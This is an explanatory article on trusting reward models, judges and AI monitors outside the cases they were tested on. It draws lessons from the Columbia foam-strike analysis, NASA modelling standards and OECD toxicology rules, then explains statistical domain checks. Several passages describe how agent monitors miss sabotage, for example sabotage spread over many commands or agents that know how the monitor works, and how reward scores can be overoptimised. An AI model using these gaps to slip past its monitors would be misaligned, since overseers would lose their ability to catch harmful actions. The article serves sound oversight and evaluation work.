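# When an AI supervisor is a model used outside its validated domain

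## Supervisor models and the limits of their validation

A supervisor model is a model whose output people use to train, score, label or watch another AI system. Developers of large language models depend on supervisor models because the systems under development produce far more text than any team of people could read. A supervisor model has its own training set and error rate, and people have checked it on only a limited range of cases. When they use it on other cases, its error rate may be quite different. Engineers who simulate glaciers and aircraft, and chemists who predict toxicity, faced this problem long before AI developers did, and they have developed rules for stating where a model's predictions deserve trust.

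### Reward models, monitors and weak supervisors

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers then train another model to produce responses that get high numbers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's judgements of chatbot answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One chatbot answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the person preferred that answer. A reward model learns from thousands of such choices, usually on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

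$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding ten points to every score does not change the probabilities, and a single score means nothing by itself. The next chatbot's behaviour depends on the scores, and it will give high-scoring kinds of response more often.

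A monitor reads a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activations (the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network) and flags problems. Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its software overnight. The monitor reads each command the agent proposes and gives it a suspicion score. Commands that score above a threshold wait for an engineer, and the rest run.

A weak supervisor is a less capable model, or a person, whose labels developers use to train a more capable model. For example, a small model that grades school algebra reliably might mark a larger model's solutions right or wrong, and the larger model would then train on the solutions marked right. If the small model marked a wrong solution right, the larger model would learn to imitate it.

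One model can fill several of these roles. A judge, for example, is a language model that reads a question and two answers and returns a verdict on which answer is better. Developers can use it as a reward model by training on its verdicts, or as an examiner if they only want to rank finished systems.

### What a held-out test measures

Developers validate a supervisor model by testing it on cases held out from training. For a reward model, they usually report the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure for judges. Because many judges favour an answer for its position, each pair is shown in both orders, and the judge gets credit only if it picks the better answer both times. A judge that chose at random each time would score 25%.

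Held-out cases normally come from the same collection as the training cases, with the same sort of prompts and the same chatbots answering them, so the measured accuracy is an estimate for further cases from that collection. Accuracy can change even when new cases differ only modestly. One of the judges that Singh and colleagues trained, built on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, scored 81.3% on fresh answers to maths questions from its training set, but 71.1% on fresh answers to new questions from the same source. Testing it only on the old questions would have overstated its accuracy on new ones by about ten points.

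Engineers keep two ideas apart here that machine learning tends to run together. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, distinguish cross-validation, which estimates accuracy on data like the training data, from validation, which establishes whether a model is acceptable for a particular purpose. They also ask modellers to specify the conditions under which they validated a model separately from the conditions under which they will apply it. Carried over to supervisor models, this gives three terms:

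- The **validated domain** is the set of cases for which tests have shown a model's outputs to be accurate enough for a stated use.
- The **application domain** is the set of cases on which people actually use the model.
- **Extrapolation** is use of the model on cases outside its validated domain.

Some extrapolation is almost unavoidable. Jakeman and colleagues' running example is a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Modellers fit it to the glacier's measured surface speed, validate it against a decade of movement in the line where the ice begins to float, and then forecast the glacier's mass in 2100. They need the model because they can't yet measure that mass. Supervisor models are in the same position, because people need them only when they can't easily check every answer themselves.

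The definition of the validated domain includes "for a stated use" because a model can be valid for one use and not for another. Biglari and Denil (2025), in *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)*, define a model's region of validity by the decisions that follow from its output. In their example, a crude formula for the motion of surrounding cars is valid wherever it leads a self-driving car to the same lane-change decision as a detailed simulation, even if the predicted paths differ. By that standard, a reward model that only chooses between two responses to one prompt needs to rank them correctly. If it instead rejects every response below a fixed cut-off, the absolute level of its scores must also be right, and training on pairs does not determine that level. A ranking test on a given set of prompts therefore validates the first use on those prompts but does not test the second. The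 method also requires a better model to compare against. For a supervisor model, that usually means expert human labels, which are scarce for the tasks where developers most want automated supervision.

A model's accuracy on held-out data can be a poor guide to its accuracy on other cases, and this is clearest when two models have the same held-out accuracy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained two types of reward model from the same language models on the same data. An explicit reward model adds a scoring layer on top of the language model. An implicit one scores a response by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under a reference model. The figures below are average accuracies over six language models, and guessing gives 50%.

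| Training data | Test cases | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | A different maths collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit and explicit models perform indistinguishably on held-out maths problems. On a second maths collection, the explicit models are nearly perfect, while the implicit models do no better than chance. Razin and colleagues trace the difference to the implicit models' reliance on particular words. In a smaller experiment with hand-written answers, the implicit models ranked every pair correctly in the original wording but preferred the wrong answer in about 98% of paraphrased pairs. The explicit models made no errors on either set.

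The chat-trained implicit models did better on maths and code than on held-out chat. A case is outside a model's validated domain if nobody has shown that the model is accurate on it. The model may still handle such a case well, but there is no evidence either way until someone tests it.

### Unfamiliar inputs, harder tasks and changed relations

A case can fall outside the validated domain because the input is unfamiliar. The maths-trained reward models in the table met chat messages and computer code, and fell to chance. Reward models also run into unfamiliar inputs without anyone choosing a new application, since training against a reward model changes the responses it has to score. Liu and colleagues point out that the newly trained model may favour responses that were rare or absent in the original preference data, so good accuracy on the old pairs guarantees little about the new ones.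 (Carried far enough, this leads to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped.)

The task can also be harder than any in the test, even when it looks familiar. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older language models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems. They then had the judges assess answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%. The questions were the same in both tests. Every judge did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The losses were smaller on a broader set of multiple-choice questions.

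Part of that loss comes from unfamiliarity with the newer models' answers. The judge with the largest drop, from 71.4% to 65.2%, had never trained on those answers, and a judge built on the same base model and trained on them reached 71.1%. But the three base models, before any training as judges, also lost between 2.7 and 4.7 points on the newer answers. Gaps in judge training cannot explain their loss, which suggests that a stronger model's mistakes are also harder to spot. More labelled examples can fix unfamiliarity, but a supervisor that cannot follow the argument it is judging may need a different kind of help.

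Finally, the relation between the signal and the right answer can change while the inputs stay the same. Until February 2018, "Jacob Zuma" was the correct answer to the PRISM question about South Africa. A reward model trained on preferences from 2017 would have learned to favour that answer and would still favour it today.

Statisticians sort these cases into two kinds, defined by the input $X$ and the right answer $Y$. In an **input shift** (covariate shift in the literature), the distribution of $X$ changes, but the right answer for each input stays the same. Unfamiliar inputs and harder tasks are both input shifts. In a **relation shift** (concept shift), the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks relation shift as the hardest kind for any learned model, because no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in what counts as correct.

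Input shift and relation shift are harder to tell apart when the inputs are entirely new. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the standard measure of relation shift is undefined wherever new inputs have no old counterparts, because there is no old right answer to compare with the new one. They instead match new inputs to nearby old ones in the way that minimizes the total distance between them, then compare the right answers within each pair. This gives a usable number, but it depends on having a sensible measure of distance between inputs and labels for the new cases.

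### Old errors in new proportions

Under an input shift, the error rate in the new setting is the old error rate reweighted by how often each kind of case now occurs. If the supervisor model itself has not changed, and the right answers have not changed, then its error rate on each kind of case is what it always was. Only the mixture differs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, write this as

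$$\text{new error} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{model wrong on } x]\right]$$

The average is over the old test cases, the fraction is each case's weight, and the last factor is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A kind of case that made up 2% of the test and makes up 20% of the new workload has a weight of 10.

Take a judge that is right on 95% of cases inside its validated domain and on 60% of cases outside it, and let $s$ be the share of the workload that lies outside. Then

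$$\text{accuracy} = 0.95(1 - s) + 0.60s = 0.95 - 0.35s$$

When a tenth of the workload falls outside the judge's validated domain, its accuracy is 91.5%. When 40% falls outside, accuracy is 81%. Out of a hundred verdicts, 19 are then wrong: 3 of the 60 inside the domain and 16 of the 40 outside it. That is nearly four times the 5% error rate in the original test, but rerunning that test would still give 95% accuracy because the judge has not changed.

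The formula fails where it is needed most, on kinds of cases that never occurred in the old test, because $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ is zero for them and the weight is undefined. Reweighting the old results could not have produced the 60% in the example. Somebody had to collect cases from outside the domain and determine the right answers.

Without those answers, an operator cannot see the fall in accuracy during ordinary use. The judge still returns a verdict on every pair in the same format, and its stated confidence often stops matching its accuracy under these conditions. The operator may well notice that the inputs have changed, since Garg and colleagues note that this is possible, though difficult. But they prove that the effect on accuracy cannot be determined from unlabelled cases without some assumption about the kind of shift.

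Suppose an agent monitored for sabotage starts issuing ambiguous commands more often. It may have taken on a new type of project, with each such command as likely to be innocent as before. Or sabotage may have become more common, making each ambiguous command more likely to be part of it. The stream of commands could look identical in both situations, but the monitor's error rate would differ. The monitor's own scores cannot distinguish the two situations. For this reason, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends judging a trained model on independent tests as well as by the reward model that trained it.

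The worked example assumed values for the share of cases outside the validated domain and the judge's accuracy on them, but an operator seldom has these numbers. Estimating the share requires a domain check, which is a procedure for deciding whether a case lies inside the domain. Even a perfect domain check would only identify the forty outside cases, and the judge would still get two in five of them wrong. Anyone who relies on a supervisor model therefore needs a way to recognize cases outside the domain and a plan for handling them.

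## How engineers and toxicologists declare where a model may be used

A domain check compares a case with a validated domain, so someone must first write that domain down. Engineers and toxicologists have standard ways of doing this. NASA adopted its own partly because of an accident in which analysts applied a damage model to debris hundreds of times larger than anything the model had been tested on.

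### Crater and the foam strike on *Columbia*

On 16 January 2003, 81 seconds after the space shuttle *Columbia* lifted off, a block of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Launch film showed the strike but not the damage. Over the following weekend, Boeing analysts estimated the foam's size and speed and entered them into Crater, a program that predicts how deeply a projectile will penetrate the tiles that protect a shuttle from the heat of re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives Crater's equation for the depth $p$:

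$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\; d\; \rho_P^{0.27}\,(V - V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the projectile's length, diameter and density, $V$ is the perpendicular component of its velocity, and $V^*$ is the velocity it needs to break the tile's coating. $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's compressive strength and density. The number 0.0195 is an empirical constant.

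Apollo engineers devised the original equation in 1966 for micrometeoroids, and shuttle engineers adapted it to tiles between 1979 and 1985. They mostly used it on launch days, to judge whether small pieces of ice falling from the tank were dangerous. The tests behind it used ice in 1978 and sprayed-on foam in 1979 and 1999. No projectile was larger than 3 cubic inches, and each test hit a single tile, although a shuttle's tiles sit in groups. Nobody tested larger debris because nobody believed it could hit the shuttle.

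The board compared the tested and approved ranges with the values for *Columbia*:

| Quantity | Tested or approved range | *Columbia*'s foam | In range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches | No |
| Block dimensions | Up to 3 × 1 × 1 inches | 20 × 10 × 6 inches | No |
| Diameter | 0.4–2.0 inches | 6 inches | No |
| Length divided by diameter | 1–20 | 3.3 | Yes |
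| Density | 1–3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot | Yes |
| Velocity | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second | Yes |
| Tile material | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200 | In part |

Four of these rows (diameter, length-to-diameter ratio, density and velocity) are inputs to the equation, and only the diameter was out of range, at three times too large. Someone who checked only those inputs, one at a time, would have missed that the volume was 400 times too large.

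The approved ranges also went beyond what had been tested. When ranges are listed separately, a projectile can fall within all of them and still be a combination that nobody has tried. For example, a cylinder two inches across and two inches long meets the limits on diameter and length-to-diameter ratio, but its volume is 6.3 cubic inches, twice that of the largest test projectile.

When the analysts entered 6 inches, they assumed that depth would keep growing in direct proportion to diameter, as the equation predicts when the length-to-diameter ratio is fixed. Going from 2 inches to 6 therefore triples the predicted depth, while tripling the density would add only about a third. No test had shown whether this proportionality holds for tiles hit by a projectile 6 inches across.

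Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction for two reasons. First, the equation leaves out a tile's dense, strong lower layer. That is a fair reason to expect shallower damage than predicted, but it isn't enough to work out how much shallower. Second, Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in its calibration tests, so engineers regarded it as a "conservative" tool.

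The second reason fails because Crater had been shown to be conservative only in tests with the same small projectiles. The board wrote that Crater's precision is unknown outside its validated limits, which means that both the size and the direction of its errors are unknown there. Operators can easily make the same mistake with a monitor. If it flags far too many harmless commands in testing, they may conclude that anything it passes must be safe, including kinds of command that the tests never contained.

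The engineer who ran Crater was certified to use it but had used it only twice before. He had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam but did not consult the more experienced Boeing team in California, which had handled such analyses until that month. Crater was quick and already approved. More detailed simulation codes could handle larger projectiles, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because checking their results against tests would take time.

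### The leading edge

The fatal breach was in the leading edge of the left wing, which is made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels rather than tiles. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the breach, *Columbia* broke up, and all seven crew members died.

The analysts had assessed the leading edge with a separate algorithm, similar in form to Crater. Engineers had calibrated it in 1984 by firing ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long at carbon-carbon to find out how thick the panels should be. At the time, they considered ice the only realistic threat. For *Columbia*, the algorithm predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at any impact angle above 15 degrees. Another analysis, of the foam's possible paths, produced one scenario in which the foam hit the leading edge, at 21 degrees.

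Taken at face value, that meant the foam would penetrate. But foam is less dense than ice, so the analysts judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. The board called this a qualitative extrapolation. The analysts had corrected for density, which made the foam less dangerous than the test projectiles, but the foam was also far larger. At 2.4 pounds per cubic foot, a block of 1,200 cubic inches weighs about 1.7 pounds, more than twenty times as much as one of the ice cylinders, which weighs a little over an ounce. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody ran another analysis of the leading edge, and the analysts never fully explained their assumptions to the managers in charge of the flight.

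Both algorithms produced alarming results outside their validated domains, and both times people reasoned their way to a reassuring conclusion. An alarming result from a model outside its domain is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the model, even though the result may well be false. Here that evidence would have been photographs of the wing in orbit, which engineers asked for and managers declined to request.

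The board found that people, too, had worked outside their domains. Managers relied on an engineer they regarded as a heat-shield expert, who wrote that the strike "should not be a problem". His expertise was in tiles, and nobody asked whether it extended to carbon-carbon. NASA also had a rule for sorting problems into "in family" (seen before, analysed and understood) and "out of family". Engineers first classified the strike as out of family. Within days, staff were comparing it in the mission log with an earlier flight's loss of foam of similar size from the same part of the tank. The comparison left out what each piece had hit, which on the earlier flight was a booster rocket.

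### NASA's terms for domain and use

NASA issued the first full version of its modelling standard in 2008, taking the board's findings into account. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), defines a model's domain of validation as the region enclosing all sets of inputs for which its responses "compare favorably with the referent". The referent is whatever the model is tested against, such as measurements of the real system, a similar system or a more detailed model. Each project has to decide what counts as a favourable comparison, and the handbook that accompanies the standard (NASA, 2026) advises doing so before testing starts, so that the results don't influence the criterion.

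The standard also defines a model's limits, the wider boundary beyond which the model stops working. Between the domain of validation and the limits, a model still returns an answer, but no test supports that answer. For example, Crater's equation will give a depth for a projectile of any diameter. Supervisor models have even wider limits, because a reward model will score almost any text that fits in its input window.

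A project under the standard also records the model's uses in stages. Developers first state an intended use. After testing, they record the permissible uses, which depend on the model's assumptions, limits and domain of validation. Anyone who later wants to apply the model writes down a proposed use and compares it with the permissible ones. If it fits, it becomes an accepted use. Otherwise, under NASA's handbook, the project can either narrow the proposal or go ahead at risk, in which case results from outside the domain must carry a warning. At the end, the project records the actual use.

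For Crater, a statement of permissible use might have read "predicting damage to single LI-900 tiles from ice or foam of up to 3 cubic inches". The proposed use in January 2003 was predicting damage to groups of tiles, some of them LI-2200, from 1,200 cubic inches of foam. Anyone who compared the two would have seen the mismatch without any calculation.

The comparison covers a model's assumptions as well as its input ranges. The handbook's example is a model of airflow that treats air as a perfect gas. This works at subsonic and low supersonic speeds but fails at the temperatures a spacecraft meets when entering a planet's atmosphere, where real gases behave differently. Supervisor models also depend on assumptions. A reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences is based on the assumption that those users can tell which answer is better, which is reasonable for restaurant suggestions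 but doubtful for tax law.

The standard has 43 requirements, but it binds only the programmes that adopt it and sets no minimum level of credibility. Projects must assess and report how well they tested a model, but decision-makers may still go ahead with a poorly tested one. The reporting requirement would still have been an improvement in 2003, when the analysts' assumptions never fully reached the managers.

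NASA added guidance on AI to the 2026 handbook. The standard's approach should suit most AI models that predict how a real system will respond, but it may suit chatbots and image generators less well. Supervisor models belong mainly in the first group, even when they are built from chatbots. A reward model predicts which answer people would prefer, and a monitor predicts whether an action is harmful, so their predictions can be checked. The handbook also warns that evaluation may be difficult or impossible when a model's training data are secret, as they often are even for models whose weights anyone can download. Many supervisor models are built from models with secret training data.

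The word "enclosing" poses a harder problem, because a region encloses points that nobody tested. If Crater is accurate for projectiles half an inch and one inch across, an engineer will trust it at three quarters of an inch, because the physics changes smoothly between those sizes. Text has no obvious equivalent of an intermediate size. A paraphrase might be the closest thing, but the implicit reward models that Razin and colleagues tested failed on paraphrases. Successful tests on a thousand prompts therefore don't mark out a region in NASA's sense unless somebody can say which prompts lie between them.

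### Toxicology and the five spaces

Toxicologists have a similar problem, because molecules don't lie along a single scale either. They use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models to predict a property such as toxicity from a substance's chemical structure. A manufacturer may submit a prediction to a regulator in place of an experiment, and the regulator must then decide whether the model applies to that substance.

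Member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004). Under these principles, such a model should come with "a defined domain of applicability". It should also come with a precise statement of the property it predicts, an unambiguous algorithm, measures of its accuracy and, if possible, an explanation in terms of chemical or biological mechanism.

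The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) describes this domain as the range of chemical structures and responses within which the model predicts with a given reliability. It names five spaces to consider when defining the domain. The right-hand column of the table gives a possible counterpart for each in a supervisor model.

| Space | Question about a substance | Possible question for a supervisor model |
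|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Are its measurable properties within the range of the training data? | Is the response as long, or the solution as many steps, as those in the tests? |
| Structural | Did the training data contain all its chemical groups? | Did the tests contain this programming language, format or kind of argument? |
| Mechanistic | Does it act on the body in a way the model accounts for? | Do the features the model relies on still make an answer good or an action harmful? |
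| Metabolic | Does the body turn it into something else? | Does the text do something different once a person or computer acts on it? |
| Response | Is the predicted value within the range of values in training? | Is the answer's quality within the range that people graded? |

Some of these carry over well to AI supervisors. Certain QSARs look for fragments of a molecule that are associated with harm. If such a model finds none, the substance may be harmless, or it may contain a harmful fragment that is missing from the model. The framework therefore calls for particular care when such a model predicts no effect. A monitor's report that it found nothing suspicious is ambiguous in the same way. The metabolic space has a close parallel in software, where a command that downloads and runs a file may look harmless until the file runs.

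The framework doesn't prescribe one way of defining the domain, because several methods are valid. It requires developers to measure accuracy inside the domain they declare, and it notes that a narrower domain generally gives better figures. A reward model's developers could raise its reported accuracy by excluding poetry from the declared domain. That would be honest as long as nobody then used the model to score poems. A buyer who sees the accuracy figure without the domain can't tell whether poetry was excluded.

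Experience since 2004 also showed regulators that a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions. The 2023 framework therefore adds a check on each individual prediction. The assessor asks whether the input was correct, whether the substance lies in the domain, whether the prediction is reliable and whether it is fit for the regulatory purpose. A prediction for a substance clearly outside the domain normally goes no further. (The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* adds a reporting format for results that combine several predictions.)

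A prediction made inside the model's domain can still be too uncertain for the decision it is meant to support. In one of the framework's examples, a regulation depends on whether a substance's solubility in water is above or below 0.10 milligrams per litre, and a model predicts 0.09 with high uncertainty. The regulator can't use that prediction because the true value could be on either side of the threshold. Similarly, if a reward model gives two responses scores that differ by 0.05, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one at about 51%. A training program will still treat that response as the better one unless someone has set a minimum gap between scores.

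### Context of use

Medical regulators focus on the decision that a model informs. A model's context of use states which question the model helps to answer and what part its output plays in the answer, alongside any other evidence. This concept is central to V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for computational models of medical devices. According to NASA's handbook, V&V 40 also borrows several concepts from NASA's standard.

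The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a similar approach for drug companies that use AI to produce evidence on safety, effectiveness or quality. It draws on the agency's existing practice for medical devices, according to Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025). Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What to Provide* describes seven steps a company would follow to establish that an AI model's output is credible for one specific context of use, with the amount of evidence depending on the risk.

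The guidance seems not to have advanced since. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had left the pace of its AI strategy uncertain by July 2026. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's guide updated that October, still described the guidance as a nonbinding draft. Readers looking for the draft may be confused because FDA (2026) now files its AI material under "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

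Risk in this sense depends on how much the model influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. NASA's standard uses the same two factors to judge how critical a model is. Suppose two companies install the same monitor, with the same validated domain and 5% miss rate. At one company, an engineer reads every command, and the monitor only sets the order. At the other, the monitor is the only check on an agent that can delete customer records. The same test results might be sufficient for the first company and far too weak for the second.

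### Three sample declarations

A declaration for a supervisor model can combine these practices. It would list the permitted use, the cases tested, the source of the correct answers, the measured accuracy and the known exclusions. The three example declarations below use invented models, of the kinds described earlier, and invented figures.

A reward model for a general chatbot:

> This model chooses the better of two answers to the same prompt. Its scores are not meant for rejecting answers below a fixed cut-off. Its developers tested it on 4,000 pairs of answers of 20 to 800 words, written by chatbots A, B and C in reply to single English prompts asking for general information, everyday advice or help with writing. Three paid raters judged each pair between January and June 2026. The model's choice matched the majority's on 78% of pairs, and on at least 72% within each topic. The tests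 contained no code, no mathematics, and no answers from a chatbot trained against this model's scores.

A monitor for a coding agent:

> This monitor scores each command that version 4 of the agent proposes, using the previous 50 commands as context. An engineer reviews every command that scores above 0.7 before it runs. The tests used 20,000 commands from Python and Go projects, including 300 in which security staff deleted tests, copied passwords or weakened access controls. The monitor flagged 91% of these and 1% of the ordinary commands. The tests did not cover other agents, sabotage spread over more than 50 commands, programs downloaded and run during the task, or an agent that knows how the monitor works.

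A weak supervisor for school algebra:

> This supervisor marks solutions right or wrong so that a larger model can train on those marked right. Teachers checked 2,000 of its marks on textbook algebra problems for ages 12 to 16. The solutions had at most 15 steps and came from three models that solve between 40% and 70% of such problems. The supervisor passed 3% of the wrong solutions and failed 5% of the right ones. The tests contained no proofs, diagrams or solutions from stronger models.

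Developers want to train a chatbot against the reward model's scores, but the tests contained no answers from such a chatbot. The weak supervisor is meant to train a larger model, which should soon solve more than 70% of the problems. The monitor's tests will be out of date when version 5 of the agent arrives. In NASA's terms, the proposed use of the first two models goes beyond the permissible use almost from the start, because successful training changes the model being supervised.

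A program can check some of the entries. Word counts, numbers of steps, dates, programming languages and the version of the agent are all either within the declared limits or not, much like Crater's diameter. Other entries have no agreed measure:

- **Topic.** "Everyday advice" has no sharp edge. One reviewer might count a question about a late tax return as everyday advice, and another might call it law.
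- **Difficulty.** A textbook's age range works for school algebra, but there is no equivalent for most requests to a chatbot. The share of problems that certain models solve is a usable substitute, though it changes with the choice of models and needs known right answers.
- **Similarity between writers.** The declaration can name chatbots A, B and C, but there is no standard way to say how much chatbot D's answers differ from theirs, or how large a difference would matter.
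- **Kinds of sabotage.** A list of known methods doesn't show how close a new method is to the ones on it.
- **The raters' competence.** Three raters may agree because they are right or because they share a misconception, and the limits of their knowledge are as hard to state as those of NASA's tile expert.

Toxicologists haven't fully solved this either. The OECD framework sets no numerical thresholds for its checks, partly because scientists haven't agreed on any. General scores of molecular similarity may not be enough, according to the framework, because a fragment that matters greatly for one property may be irrelevant to another. Text presents the same problem, since changing one digit in a solution can make a right answer wrong while leaving the solution almost identical by most measures of similarity. Toxicologists can at least describe what a model's training data covers in a shared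 vocabulary of atoms, bonds and chemical groups, but developers of supervisor models have no comparable vocabulary for the qualities that make an answer good or a command harmful.

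## Measuring whether a case lies inside the domain

A program can compare a new case with tested ones if someone describes both in numbers, even without a shared vocabulary for text. These numbers, called features, might be an answer's length, the number of steps in a solution, or the thousands of values a language model computes while reading the text. The program then scores how far the new case lies from a reference set of earlier cases. It passes the case if the score is below a threshold and flags it otherwise.

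Chemists and materials scientists usually take the model's training data as the reference set. For a supervisor model, a better choice is the set of cases where people have checked its output, because a model can train on a case and still judge it incorrectly. The same formulas work for either set.

### Ranges and convex hulls

The simplest check passes a case if every feature lies between the lowest and highest values in the reference set:

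$$\min_i x_{ij} \le x_j \le \max_i x_{ij} \quad \text{for every feature } j$$

Like Crater's separate limits, such ranges can admit combinations that nobody has tried. Suppose people tested a judge on solutions of 100 to 800 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and 2 to 20 steps, and the longer solutions had more steps. A 780-token solution with two steps would pass the range check, although no tested solution resembled it. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) describe this weakness in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, and note that range checks also can't detect gaps in the data inside the ranges. Chemists can reduce the first problem by rotating the axes to follow the main directions in which the data vary, but the check still misses the gaps.

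A convex hull fits more tightly. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the reference points. In general, it contains every point that is a weighted average of reference points:

$$x = \sum_i w_i x_i, \quad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The two-step solution of 780 tokens would now fall outside the hull. But a hull can also include regions that contain no reference points. If the reference points lie on a circle, the hull includes the empty disc inside it, as Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*.

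Hulls also become useless when there are more features than cases. Three points in a room form only a flat triangle, and a fourth point will almost never lie exactly in its plane. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) argues more generally that when there are more dimensions than observations, a new point almost never falls inside the hull. A thousand tested answers, each described by 4,000 features, would therefore have a hull that excludes almost every new answer.

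### Leverage and Mahalanobis distance

Leverage measures how far a case lies from the centre of the reference set, relative to how spread out that set is. If $X$ is a table with one row for each reference case and one column for each feature, plus a column of ones, the leverage of a new case $x$ is

$$h = x^T (X^T X)^{-1} x$$

With a single feature, this reduces to

$$h = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

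Suppose a judge was validated on 100 answers with a mean length of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 100. The sum of squared deviations in the denominator of the leverage formula is 99 × 100², or 990,000. An answer of 450 tokens is 150 above the mean, so its leverage is 0.01 + 22,500/990,000, or about 0.03. An answer of 1,200 tokens has a leverage of 0.01 + 810,000/990,000, or about 0.83.

The leverages of the reference cases always average $p/n$, where $p$ is the number of parameters in a linear model with these features. Here $p$ is 2 (a constant and a slope), so the average is 0.02. Chemists usually set the warning level at three times the average, which gives 0.06. The 450-token answer is below this level, and the 1,200-token answer is far above it. The check flags answers shorter than about 78 tokens or longer than about 522.

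Some authors use $p$ to count only the features and add one for the constant, so they write the warning level as $3(p+1)/n$. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, a study of long-lasting industrial chemicals, uses this version and combines leverage with a range check.

In a linear regression, leverage is the variance of the fitted prediction divided by the variance of the noise. The prediction for the 1,200-token answer would therefore have about 25 times the variance of the one for the 450-token answer. A judge built from a language model isn't a linear regression on length, so leverage doesn't give the variance of its predictions and is just another measure of distance.

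Leverage is misleading when the reference cases form separate groups. Suppose that 50 of the hundred tested answers had 200 tokens and the other 50 had 400. The mean is still 300 and the standard deviation still almost exactly 100. An answer of 300 tokens gets the lowest possible leverage, 0.01, even though every tested answer was 100 tokens shorter or longer.

Mahalanobis distance is closely related. It divides out the spread of each feature and the correlations between features:

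$$D^2 = (x - \bar{x})^T S^{-1} (x - \bar{x}), \qquad h = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{D^2}{n-1}$$

Here $S$ is the covariance matrix of the reference set. With one feature, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean, which is 9 for the 1,200-token answer.

With two or more features, the correlations between them matter. Suppose length and number of steps have a correlation of 0.9. A solution 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.5. A solution 1.5 standard deviations above average in length but 1.5 below in steps has a distance of about 6.7. The ordinary distance from the centre is about 2.1 for both. Mahalanobis distance can thus flag a long solution with few steps that a range check would miss. It assumes that the reference set is one cloud with a dense middle, and it can't be computed when features outnumber cases, because the covariance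 matrix $S$ then has no inverse.

### Nearest neighbours and kernel density

Measuring from nearby cases instead of the centre solves the problem of separate groups. A common score is the average distance to the $k$ nearest reference cases, often with $k = 5$:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x - x_{(i)} \rVert$$

Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, describe several variants, which they wanted to use as a warning for models that predict the yield of vaccine production. One score is the distance to the fifth neighbour alone. Another averages the five arrows from the new case to its neighbours and measures the length of the result. The arrows largely cancel out if the case has neighbours on all sides, but they all point the same way if it lies beyond the edge of the data. A third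 score uses the angle between two cases' feature vectors and ignores their length.

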